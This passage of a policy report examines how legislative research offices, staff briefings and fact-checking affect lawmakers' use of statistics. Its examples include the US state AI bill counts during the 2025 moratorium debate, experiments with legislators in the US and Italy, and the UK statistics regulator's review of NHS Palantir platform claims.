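The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) appeared on June 4, after the House had passed the ten-year moratorium and four weeks before the Senate removed it. It reports that at least 48 states and Puerto Rico had introduced more than 1,000 bills that year that "include the term AI". The next sentence explains that these range from commemorative resolutions to task forces and disclosure rules. The report makes clear what it counted, so a staffer who read both sentences would have known not to call the 1,000 bills regulations.

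CRS took the count from the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) and did not compare it with any other tracker, such as the privacy professionals' much shorter list. The section on state laws does not give the number of laws enacted. It lists examples of state legislation affecting private developers and deployers, but one, a Washington law, only sets up a task force.

NCSL was an interested party. Three weeks earlier, it had announced its "strong opposition" to the moratorium in a press release (NCSL, 2025). Nothing indicates that this affected the count, and a high count mostly helped the moratorium's supporters. Still, CRS could have mentioned NCSL's opposition.

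CRS handled definitions better. It explains that a legal definition of AI has to be broad enough to cover later technology and narrow enough for companies to know whether a law applies to them. It suggests that Congress could write a common definition into any federal law. It also gives a useful baseline: since 2017, members had introduced hundreds of bills mentioning AI, and Congress had enacted fewer than 30, nearly half of them as provisions in spending or defense bills.

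The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a list dated November 20, names about 75 reports, videos and short papers on AI. Ten concern data centers and other infrastructure, including papers on electricity and on water. No title mentions the moratorium or preemption, and the only one plainly about state laws covers liability in health care. The list is a selection, and CRS may have answered dozens of confidential questions on preemption. But the list identifies no public comparison of the bill counts that both sides had been quoting for 18 months.

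The European Parliament has two sources of research, and both wrote about the Digital Omnibus. Its own research service published the briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026). Niestadt attributes the savings estimate to the Commission but gives only the top of the range. She reports that the Commission had not written an impact assessment, quotes the official guidance on when one is needed, and sets out the views of industry, consumer groups, doctors and data protection authorities. She also writes that the Commission had once estimated that the AI Act would cost companies at most €10,000, but doesn't say whether that is per system, per company or per year. The contractors' study behind the Commission's estimate gave €29,277 for a single high-risk system, so a legislator who repeated the €10,000 figure could easily mislead people.

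One of Parliament's committees also paid a consultancy, Visionary Analytics, for a study, *A Digital Omnibus* (Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė, 2026). It too repeats the Commission's savings totals with attribution, but it also examines the word "simplification", separating changes that only remove duplicate paperwork from changes that weaken people's rights, such as a narrower definition of personal data. Its first recommendation is that Parliament demand better evidence for each major amendment, including who would save how much. The outside contractors were free to recommend this, whereas the research service only described the debate.

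These papers identified who produced the disputed figures, and CRS also explained what the figures included, but none of the papers recalculated them. This gave legislators more information than most press coverage did, and it took far less time than a GAO audit.

### Do staff briefings change what legislators do?

The best evidence comes from an experiment that the political scientist Adam Zelizer reports in *Legislating while Learning* (2018). He ran it in the lower chamber of an American state legislature, which he does not name, while working as an intern for the Veterans Caucus, a bipartisan group of members interested in veterans' issues. For each of 76 legislators, he picked four of 16 veterans bills at random and gave a private briefing on them, with a one-page report on the current law, the problem, the proposed change and the cost. All 76 agreed to meet him.

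He then looked at which bills each legislator cosponsored, meaning signed as a supporter. Legislators cosponsored 8.1 percent of the bills on which they had no briefing (74 of 912 legislator-bill pairs) and 13.5 percent of the bills on which they had one (41 of 304). Because Zelizer assigned the briefings at random, the 5.4-point difference is good evidence that they increased cosponsorship, though the true effect could be anywhere from about 1 to 10 points. The relative increase is more than 60 percent, but it amounts to about 16 extra signatures.

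One bill contained a serious drafting error, and Zelizer's briefings pointed it out. About 76 percent of legislators briefed on that bill voted for it, compared with about 93 percent of those who were not. Zelizer finds this reassuring because legislators responded to a flaw and not only to party. However, the sponsor had corrected the error before the vote, so some legislators may have opposed the bill because of information that was accurate when they heard it but out of date when they voted. The size of the effect is very uncertain because the comparison covers only 76 legislators and one bill, which Zelizer singled out afterward.

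Briefings had the most influence on legislators who were already inclined to agree with the sponsor. Zelizer measured that inclination by how many of the sponsor's other bills each legislator had signed. Among those with an average score, the share who cosponsored a bill rose from 5.1 to 10.7 percent, while the share among those with low scores hardly changed. Better information can therefore make legislators' positions more divided. In a separate experiment, however, a bipartisan group of first-term legislators picked bills at random to discuss at its meetings, and support for those bills rose most among members of the party that had not sponsored them.

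Zelizer (2019) concludes in *When one state legislator changes their position, expect others to follow* that changing one person's mind can change others' too. The legislators Zelizer studied often shared offices, and briefing one made an officemate more likely to support the bill, with nearly 80 percent of the effect of a direct briefing. A research office that writes for one member may therefore influence several, and its mistakes may spread the same way.

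The setting was unusually favorable. Most of the bills had no lobbyists against them, and none of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans. Few legislators want to look hostile to veterans, and signing a bill is easier than voting against one's party. The experiment shows that legislators respond to neutral information when they have little other information. Like the Danish and Brazilian experiments, it didn't test responses to two conflicting numbers.

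A follow-up in the same legislature came close to testing whether the source matters. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, had a legislative staffer and a veterans' advocate give the same information to different legislators, chosen at random. After statistical adjustment, the staffer's briefings raised cosponsorship by 4.0 points and the advocate's lowered it by 1.2. The researchers conclude that staff may be more credible than outside advocates. But the staffer's effect has a standard error of 3.1 points, so it could easily be zero, and the difference between the two messengers could also be due to chance. Emails from professional lobbyists in three further experiments had no detectable effect, but those experiments measured whether legislators tweeted support for a budget item, which hardly any did.

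The same state once had a joint committee on veterans' affairs, which it abolished in a wider reorganization. The typical House member then went from cosponsoring 12.5 percent of veterans bills to 4.7 percent, while support for other bills didn't fall in the same way. This hints that legislators support fewer bills on a subject when they lose a source of information about it, but other things may have changed at the same time, so the evidence is weaker than the experiment's.

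Research on staff capacity mostly relies on such comparisons. Hertel-Fernandez found in a 2014 study that state legislators with less time and staff made more use of ready-made bills from the American Legislative Exchange Council, which brings together companies and conservative legislators. In 2019 Joshua Jansa, Eric Hansen and Virginia Gray reported that legislatures with fewer resources copied more wording from other states' laws. Both results fit the idea that legislators borrow from outside when they can't do the work themselves. But legislatures with small staffs also tend to have short sessions and low pay, and these studies can't fully separate the effects of the three.

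### What holds the offices back

Speed is the most obvious problem. GAO published its piracy report 18 months after Congress ordered it, and its patent report 23 months after. Congress considered the AI moratorium for less than two months, so a research office could have helped only if it already had the answer.

Confidentiality protects members who want to ask a basic question, but it also lets them share only the answers that help their case. Suppose a senator asks CRS how many state laws the moratorium would block, hoping for a small number. If the answer is large, the senator can withhold the memo, and other senators won't know it exists. GAO's reports are harder to suppress, although the member who requested one can usually delay its release by up to 30 days.

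Offices that depend on both parties also have reason to avoid conclusions that either one dislikes. In September 2012 CRS withdrew a report that found little connection between cuts in top tax rates and economic growth, after Senate Republicans objected to its findings and wording. It published an updated version in December, after the presidential election. Describing both sides' positions is safer for these offices, but it gives legislators little help when one side's number is wrong.

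Neutral offices also rely on data from interested parties. FBI and Commerce Department officials told GAO that they used industry statistics on counterfeiting and gathered none of their own. For the patent study, GAO checked its results against data from RPX, which had a commercial interest in the findings. These offices can test outside data and explain its limits, but they can't make companies keep records.

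Legislative research services are also vulnerable to politics. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed the Librarian of Congress, whose institution includes CRS. That summer House appropriators proposed cutting GAO's budget of about $812 million by almost half. GAO was then investigating whether the administration had illegally withheld money that Congress had approved, and had already found that it had in some cases. Congress eventually kept the budget roughly level. During the government shutdown that autumn, GAO announced that it could not publish reports and that the vast majority of its staff could not work. The 15-year term of its head, Gene Dodaro, expired in December 2025, and Orice Williams Brown became acting head. The president nominates the permanent head after a commission of congressional leaders suggests names.

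### Should Congress revive its technology office?

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to study the effects of new technology. A board of six Democrats and six Republicans, half from each chamber, chose its studies. A panel of outside experts and interested parties criticized the drafts but did not have to agree, and each report ended with options instead of a recommendation. After Republicans won both chambers in 1994, they cut off its funding, about $22 million a year, arguing that it was slow and duplicated work that others could do. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so new funding would be enough to reopen it. In 2019 the House approved $6 million for this, but the Senate did not agree.

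Supporters of a technology office argue that no existing office combines technical depth with a long-term outlook. CRS mostly summarizes other people's research, and GAO's auditors are used to examining programs already in place. A technology office could have spent 2023 and 2024 working out how to classify AI systems and state AI laws. Both sides in the 2025 debate would have had a common set of categories and would have had to explain any departure from it. The office's cost would be tiny compared with most of what Congress spends on technology.

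Opponents reply that GAO already does this work. It has published technology assessments since 2002 and set up a science and technology team in 2019. That year, in a review requested by Congress, the National Academy of Public Administration recommended strengthening GAO and CRS and adding a small science and technology advisory office. It did not recommend reviving the Office of Technology Assessment. A new office would also be easy to close, since it would have few defenders and Congress has closed one before. Some disputes would remain, since engineers are no better placed than lawyers to decide whether a deepfake law should be counted as an AI law.

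The case for a new office depends largely on whether it could start work before anyone needs the answer. If it waited for committees to request studies, it would face the same delays as GAO. A cheaper first step would be for Congress to have CRS keep a public table of state AI laws, showing which impose duties on private companies, which bind only governments and which a given preemption bill would block. CRS already has lawyers who read statutes, and anyone could check the classifications against the text. Updating the table every month would be tedious, but lawmakers could have used it to answer the question that neither side answered in 2025.

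## Does fact-checking make lawmakers more accurate?

Fact-checking probably makes the politicians it reaches say fewer false things, but it reaches very few of them and works poorly on statistics that are accurate but misleading. In an Italian experiment, members of parliament made roughly 40 to 55 percent fewer incorrect statements after a fact-checking organization publicly corrected them, though that result comes from only ten politicians. In a larger American experiment, the effect depends on a handful of cases.

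Fact-checkers are mostly journalists who investigate a public statement and publish a verdict on it. Unlike research services, they choose the claims themselves and name the person who made them. Supporters hope politicians will check their numbers before making a claim, to avoid embarrassment.

### A warning by post

In *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites*, Nyhan and Reifler (2014) tested whether the threat of a fact-check is enough to make lawmakers more accurate. Before the November 2012 election, they randomly assigned 1,169 state legislators to three groups of about 390. The legislators came from nine states where PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organization, had a local affiliate.

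Legislators in the first group received three rounds of letters between August and October. The researchers reminded them that PolitiFact was active in their state, wrote that politicians caught lying risk their careers, and enclosed two articles with PolitiFact's worst rating, "pants on fire". A placebo group received letters saying only that the researchers were studying the accuracy of legislators' statements, to control for any tendency to be more careful when watched. The rest received nothing. The warnings seem to have annoyed some recipients, since only 21 percent returned an enclosed postcard, compared with 34 percent of the placebo group.

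Nobody can check everything that 1,169 legislators say, so Nyhan and Reifler counted public criticism instead. They recorded which legislators received a PolitiFact rating of "half true" or worse by Election Day. A research assistant who did not know the groups also searched a news database for articles and blog posts questioning a specific claim. The study gives the split between the last two groups only as rates, from which one can work out these numbers:

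| Group | Negative PolitiFact rating | Claim questioned in the media | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning letters | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Placebo letters | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| No letters | 5 | 3 | 8 |

Critics questioned the accuracy of 1.3 percent of the warned legislators and 2.8 percent of the other two groups combined, a reduction of about 55 percent. If the letters had made no difference, a gap at least that large in the expected direction would have occurred by chance about 3 percent of the time. Researchers more often count equally large gaps in either direction, which doubles the figure to nearly 6 percent, just above the usual 5 percent cutoff. For PolitiFact ratings alone, the difference could easily be due to chance.

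Negative ratings were so rare that the choice of comparison group matters a great deal. The warned group had only three fewer cases than the group that received no letters. The placebo group had six more cases than the no-letter group, although a letter about a study of accuracy should, if anything, have made legislators more careful. That difference is probably due to chance, and it is twice as large as the difference between the warned and no-letter groups.

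Criticism is also an indirect measure of accuracy, because a legislator can avoid it by making fewer checkable claims. Nyhan and Reifler found no sign that warned legislators appeared in the news less or put less on their websites, but they did not check whether the legislators' statements had become vaguer.

In 2022, Siyuan Ma, Daniel Bergan and colleagues published a conceptual replication, which tests the same idea in a different setting. They studied statements on Twitter during President Trump's first impeachment and found only limited evidence that fact-checking deterred misinformation. The effect may be weaker than it appeared from the 2012 letters. An impeachment is also a difficult test, because a politician's supporters may reward a false claim that helps their side.

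### Correcting one Italian politician a week

Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio (2026), in *Fact-Checking Politicians*, tested real fact-checks with Pagella Politica, Italy's leading fact-checking organization. They followed 55 middle-ranking members of parliament for 16 weeks in 2021. They collected the politicians' statements from Italy's main news agencies, used software to pick out the checkable ones, and had Pagella Politica identify which were incorrect.

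Each week for ten weeks, the researchers randomly chose one politician who had made an incorrect statement the week before, then randomly chose one of that politician's incorrect statements. Pagella Politica published its verdict the following Monday and tagged the politician on Twitter. The researchers also advertised a video of each fact-check in the area around parliament so that other politicians would know about it. Fact-checkers normally choose whom to check, often because a claim is prominent, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the check from the effect of whatever made the claim prominent. Choosing at random largely solves this problem.

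The ten politicians averaged 0.67 incorrect statements a week before the fact-checks began. After a fact-check, that average fell by 0.38 relative to politicians whom Pagella Politica had not checked, and the reduction lasted up to eight weeks.

Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because politicians enter the draw after a bad week, and an average week usually follows a bad one. Mattozzi and colleagues therefore also compared the ten with politicians who had made an incorrect statement in the same week and were eligible but not drawn. This comparison gives the better estimate, a reduction of 0.27 a week, or about 40 percent. It still rests on ten people, nine of them from parties the researchers class as populist. Pagella Politica also judged the later statements, knowing whom it had corrected.

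The ten politicians made about as many correct statements after the fact-checks as before, so they did not replace false claims with true ones. The researchers conclude that politicians partly turn to vaguer language to escape scrutiny, but their averages suggest that this shift was small. Before the fact-checks, the ten made about 52 statements a week, nearly 97 percent of them uncheckable. The estimated changes raise that share by less than half a percentage point. The politicians mostly made fewer statements, by about six or seven a week, and even that drop is statistically uncertain.

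Mattozzi and colleagues found that politicians who had already received a negative fact-check in the previous year reacted more strongly to a new one, and argue that each further correction harms a politician more than the last. Only two of the ten politicians had received an earlier one, so this argument is little more than a guess. Party and committee colleagues of the corrected politicians did not become more careful. By contrast, Adam Zelizer's briefings in an American legislature also influenced the officemates of the people he briefed.

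In the American experiment, Nyhan and Reifler had a large sample but counted only the errors that somebody noticed. Their letters also combined a reminder about PolitiFact with a warning about careers, so one can't tell which part worked. In the Italian experiment, Mattozzi and colleagues examined nearly everything their politicians said in public, but few of those politicians received a fact-check. Neither experiment compares a place that has fact-checkers with one that doesn't. Mattozzi and colleagues consider that comparison impossible because every politician already runs some risk of being checked.

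### How often does anyone check?

The threat of fact-checking works only if it is credible, and most state legislators face little risk of being checked. Duke Reporters' Lab's *Vast gaps in fact-checking across the U.S. allow politicians to elude scrutiny* (2023) reports that in 2022, 25 states had no media outlet that consistently checked political statements. State and local fact-checkers checked at least one statement from only 19 of the 50 governors.

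Poynter (2023), a journalism institute, reports 77 checks of state legislators in the same study, 6 percent of all the claims checked. The United States has roughly 7,400 state legislators, so even if each check had concerned a different one, only about 1 percent would have been checked. Nyhan and Reifler chose states with a PolitiFact affiliate, so their result is weak evidence about other states.

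Fact-checking coverage has since shrunk. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counts 61 American fact-checking projects at the end of 2025, down from 65 a year earlier. The Washington Post dropped its Fact Checker column after almost 20 years. Some local newsrooms have joined a project that publishes "fact briefs", which answer a factual question with yes or no. These are cheap to produce and easy to understand, but in 2025 the question "Have states introduced more than 1,000 AI bills this year?" would have gotten a yes, which readers who had heard that states were stifling the industry might have taken as confirmation.

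### Accurate and misleading

PolitiFact's six-point scale includes a rating for accurate but misleading statements, "Half true", which covers claims that leave out important details or take things out of context. Both experiments counted "Half true" ratings as negative, so in principle they covered misleading statistics as well as false ones.

Fact-checkers can have difficulty deciding which details are important. Suppose one legislator cites the 1,000 state AI bills and another cites the 26 laws with duties on companies. A checker can confirm both numbers. But to call either statement misleading, the checker must also decide whether the debate is about the volume of proposals, the laws in force or the laws a federal ban would block, which is what the two legislators disagree about. If the checker rates both statements "true", the ratings don't help a colleague decide how to vote.

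Fact-checking works better when a speaker misstates what a number counts. A claim of "1,200 AI laws" is wrong if the speaker means laws in force, and a checker can show this by looking up the bills. The speaker can then replace "laws" with "bills" and go on making the same argument, or drop the number and complain of a "patchwork", which is much harder to rate.

PolitiFact covered the bill count in June 2025, while the Senate was debating the moratorium on state AI rules. Tuquero (2025) explained the proposal without rating any statement. Citing the National Conference of State Legislatures, Tuquero wrote that state lawmakers had filed more than 1,000 AI bills that year. The same sentence gave the number of measures adopted or enacted, at least 75 in 28 states and the Virgin Islands, so readers could see that most of the 1,000 bills were not laws.

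Tuquero also went through the legislatures' database and listed the main subjects of the enacted laws, such as health, government use, crime and elections. But the article does not say how many of the laws put duties on companies or how many the moratorium would have stopped. It also opens by confusing two things it later separates. After mentioning the hundreds of bills that legislators had filed, it continues, "Those laws wouldn't be possible for 10 years", but some would have been, because the House text exempted laws that make AI easier to buy or use.

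An explainer like this is probably more useful to legislators than a rating because it puts the competing numbers side by side and names their source. It is also less threatening because it gives nobody a bad grade, but most of the evidence that fact-checks change politicians' behavior comes from fact-checks that embarrass them.

Politicians also use fact-checks against each other, and each side can pick the ratings that help it, as it can with statistics. According to the American Press Institute, members of Congress cited media fact-checks 80 times in floor speeches and debates in 2013 and 2014, to support their own claims or attack an opponent's.

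Interested parties also use the fact-check format. The Consumer Federation of America's paper on state AI bills answers supporters of preemption under the label "FACT", and the White House issued a "fact sheet" on its December 2025 order. Such papers can be accurate, but the organizations behind them choose which claims to examine and rarely examine their own side's. A staff member can ask whether the organization has ever disputed an ally's claim. PolitiFact has rated politicians of both parties, but advocacy groups usually have no such record.

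### Britain's statistics regulator

The United Kingdom has an official body for this work, the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR). It is the regulatory arm of the UK Statistics Authority, which is independent of ministers. Anyone can complain to the OSR about a misleading figure, and it publishes its findings, often as a letter to the person who complained or the politician responsible. It can't fine anyone or make a minister retract a number.

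The UK Statistics Authority takes up complaints about both government and opposition. In May 2026 it wrote to the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, about a statement she had made in Parliament on unemployment and benefits. In August its interim chair answered a complaint from the Conservative MP James Cartlidge about a government claim to have delivered a £270 billion increase in defense spending over the parliament (Young (2026), in *Letter from Penny Young to James Cartlidge MP defence spending*). The Authority called such claims "incorrect and misleading", according to Markson (2026), in *Stats watchdog*. Britain spends roughly £60 billion to £70 billion a year on defense, so £270 billion is about four years of total defense spending.

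A harder case involved software. In November 2023 NHS England, which runs the English health service, gave a £330 million contract to a group led by the American company Palantir for a system that connects hospitals' data. NHS England's *NHS Federated Data Platform uptake and benefits* (2026) lists the results under headings that begin with "Impact". By March 2026, hospitals using the scheduling tool had treated 111,589 "additional" patients in operating theaters. At hospitals using OPTICA, a discharge-planning tool, delays for patients who stayed more than seven days had fallen by 13.58 percent.

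Both figures compare the same hospitals before and after they adopted the software. If a hospital treated 1,000 patients a month before and 1,080 after, all 80 additional patients count as the software's effect under this method. But if similar hospitals without the software also grew by 8 percent, the software contributed nothing.

Ministers repeated the numbers in Parliament as results of the system. In one written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *NHS*, a minister said the platform was "delivering for the NHS" and that more than 100,000 additional patients had been "supported" to have procedures. In another, on the same site, a minister said 7 percent of nearly 94,000 cancer patients had a faster diagnosis. NHS England's figure was a 6.8 percent average improvement, at two hospital trusts, against a target for diagnosing or ruling out cancer within 28 days. It was not a share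 of the 94,000 patients, who came from five trusts.

The campaign group Foxglove found that around 30 percent of hospitals using the scheduling tools were doing fewer procedures than before (Adshead, 2026, *NHS trusts operating on fewer patients with Palantir FDP, warns Foxglove*). This finding and NHS England's figure of 111,589 can both be true, because gains at the other hospitals may outweigh the losses. Foxglove's figure has the same weakness as NHS England's, since a hospital may do fewer procedures for reasons unrelated to its software.

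In June 2026 NHS England added a warning to its methods page that it could not draw conclusions about cause and effect. Foxglove, other groups and members of the public complained to the regulator, which published its findings in July. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *NHS England Federated Data Platform (FDP)* reports that NHS England agreed to put the warning on the main page, announce changes to its methods, and plan the release of figures for individual trusts. It had also commissioned an independent evaluation from Imperial College. BMJ Group's *Palantir* reports that NHS England's own statisticians had not cleared the figures before publication, and the regulator wanted them to have a larger role.

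By then the Health Foundation, a research charity, had made a better comparison. It had examined discharges at the trusts using OPTICA and found no evidence of a measurable improvement, according to a letter from the Office for Statistics Regulation. The regulator did not rule on whether the software worked or ask NHS England to withdraw the numbers. Foxglove nevertheless announced the findings under the headline *Ministers must correct record on NHS Palantir claims after stats watchdog criticism*, although the demand for a correction was Foxglove's own.

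The dispute continued in August, when *NHS data counters claims* (Koopman, 2026) reported that, according to NHS data, the tool had cut delays by as much as 28 percent. That is twice the earlier average, but it is a best-case figure.

The regulator got the producer of a statistic to change how it publishes the number, which a newspaper rating seldom does. It could do so because NHS England is a public body that has to follow an official code of practice. The regulator would have less influence over a trade association's count of AI bills. It acted on complaints, so ministers had been using the figures in public well before it stepped in. Nobody seems to have tested experimentally whether its letters make politicians more careful.

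On November 16 the health minister James Frith told members of Parliament that the contract would run for two more years, to March 2029, while the government sought new bids, according to *Palantir and the NHS* by EveryDoctor, a campaign group that opposes the deal. The government gave continuity of care as its reason, which does not depend on the disputed figures. The Imperial College evaluation may matter more when ministers choose the next supplier.
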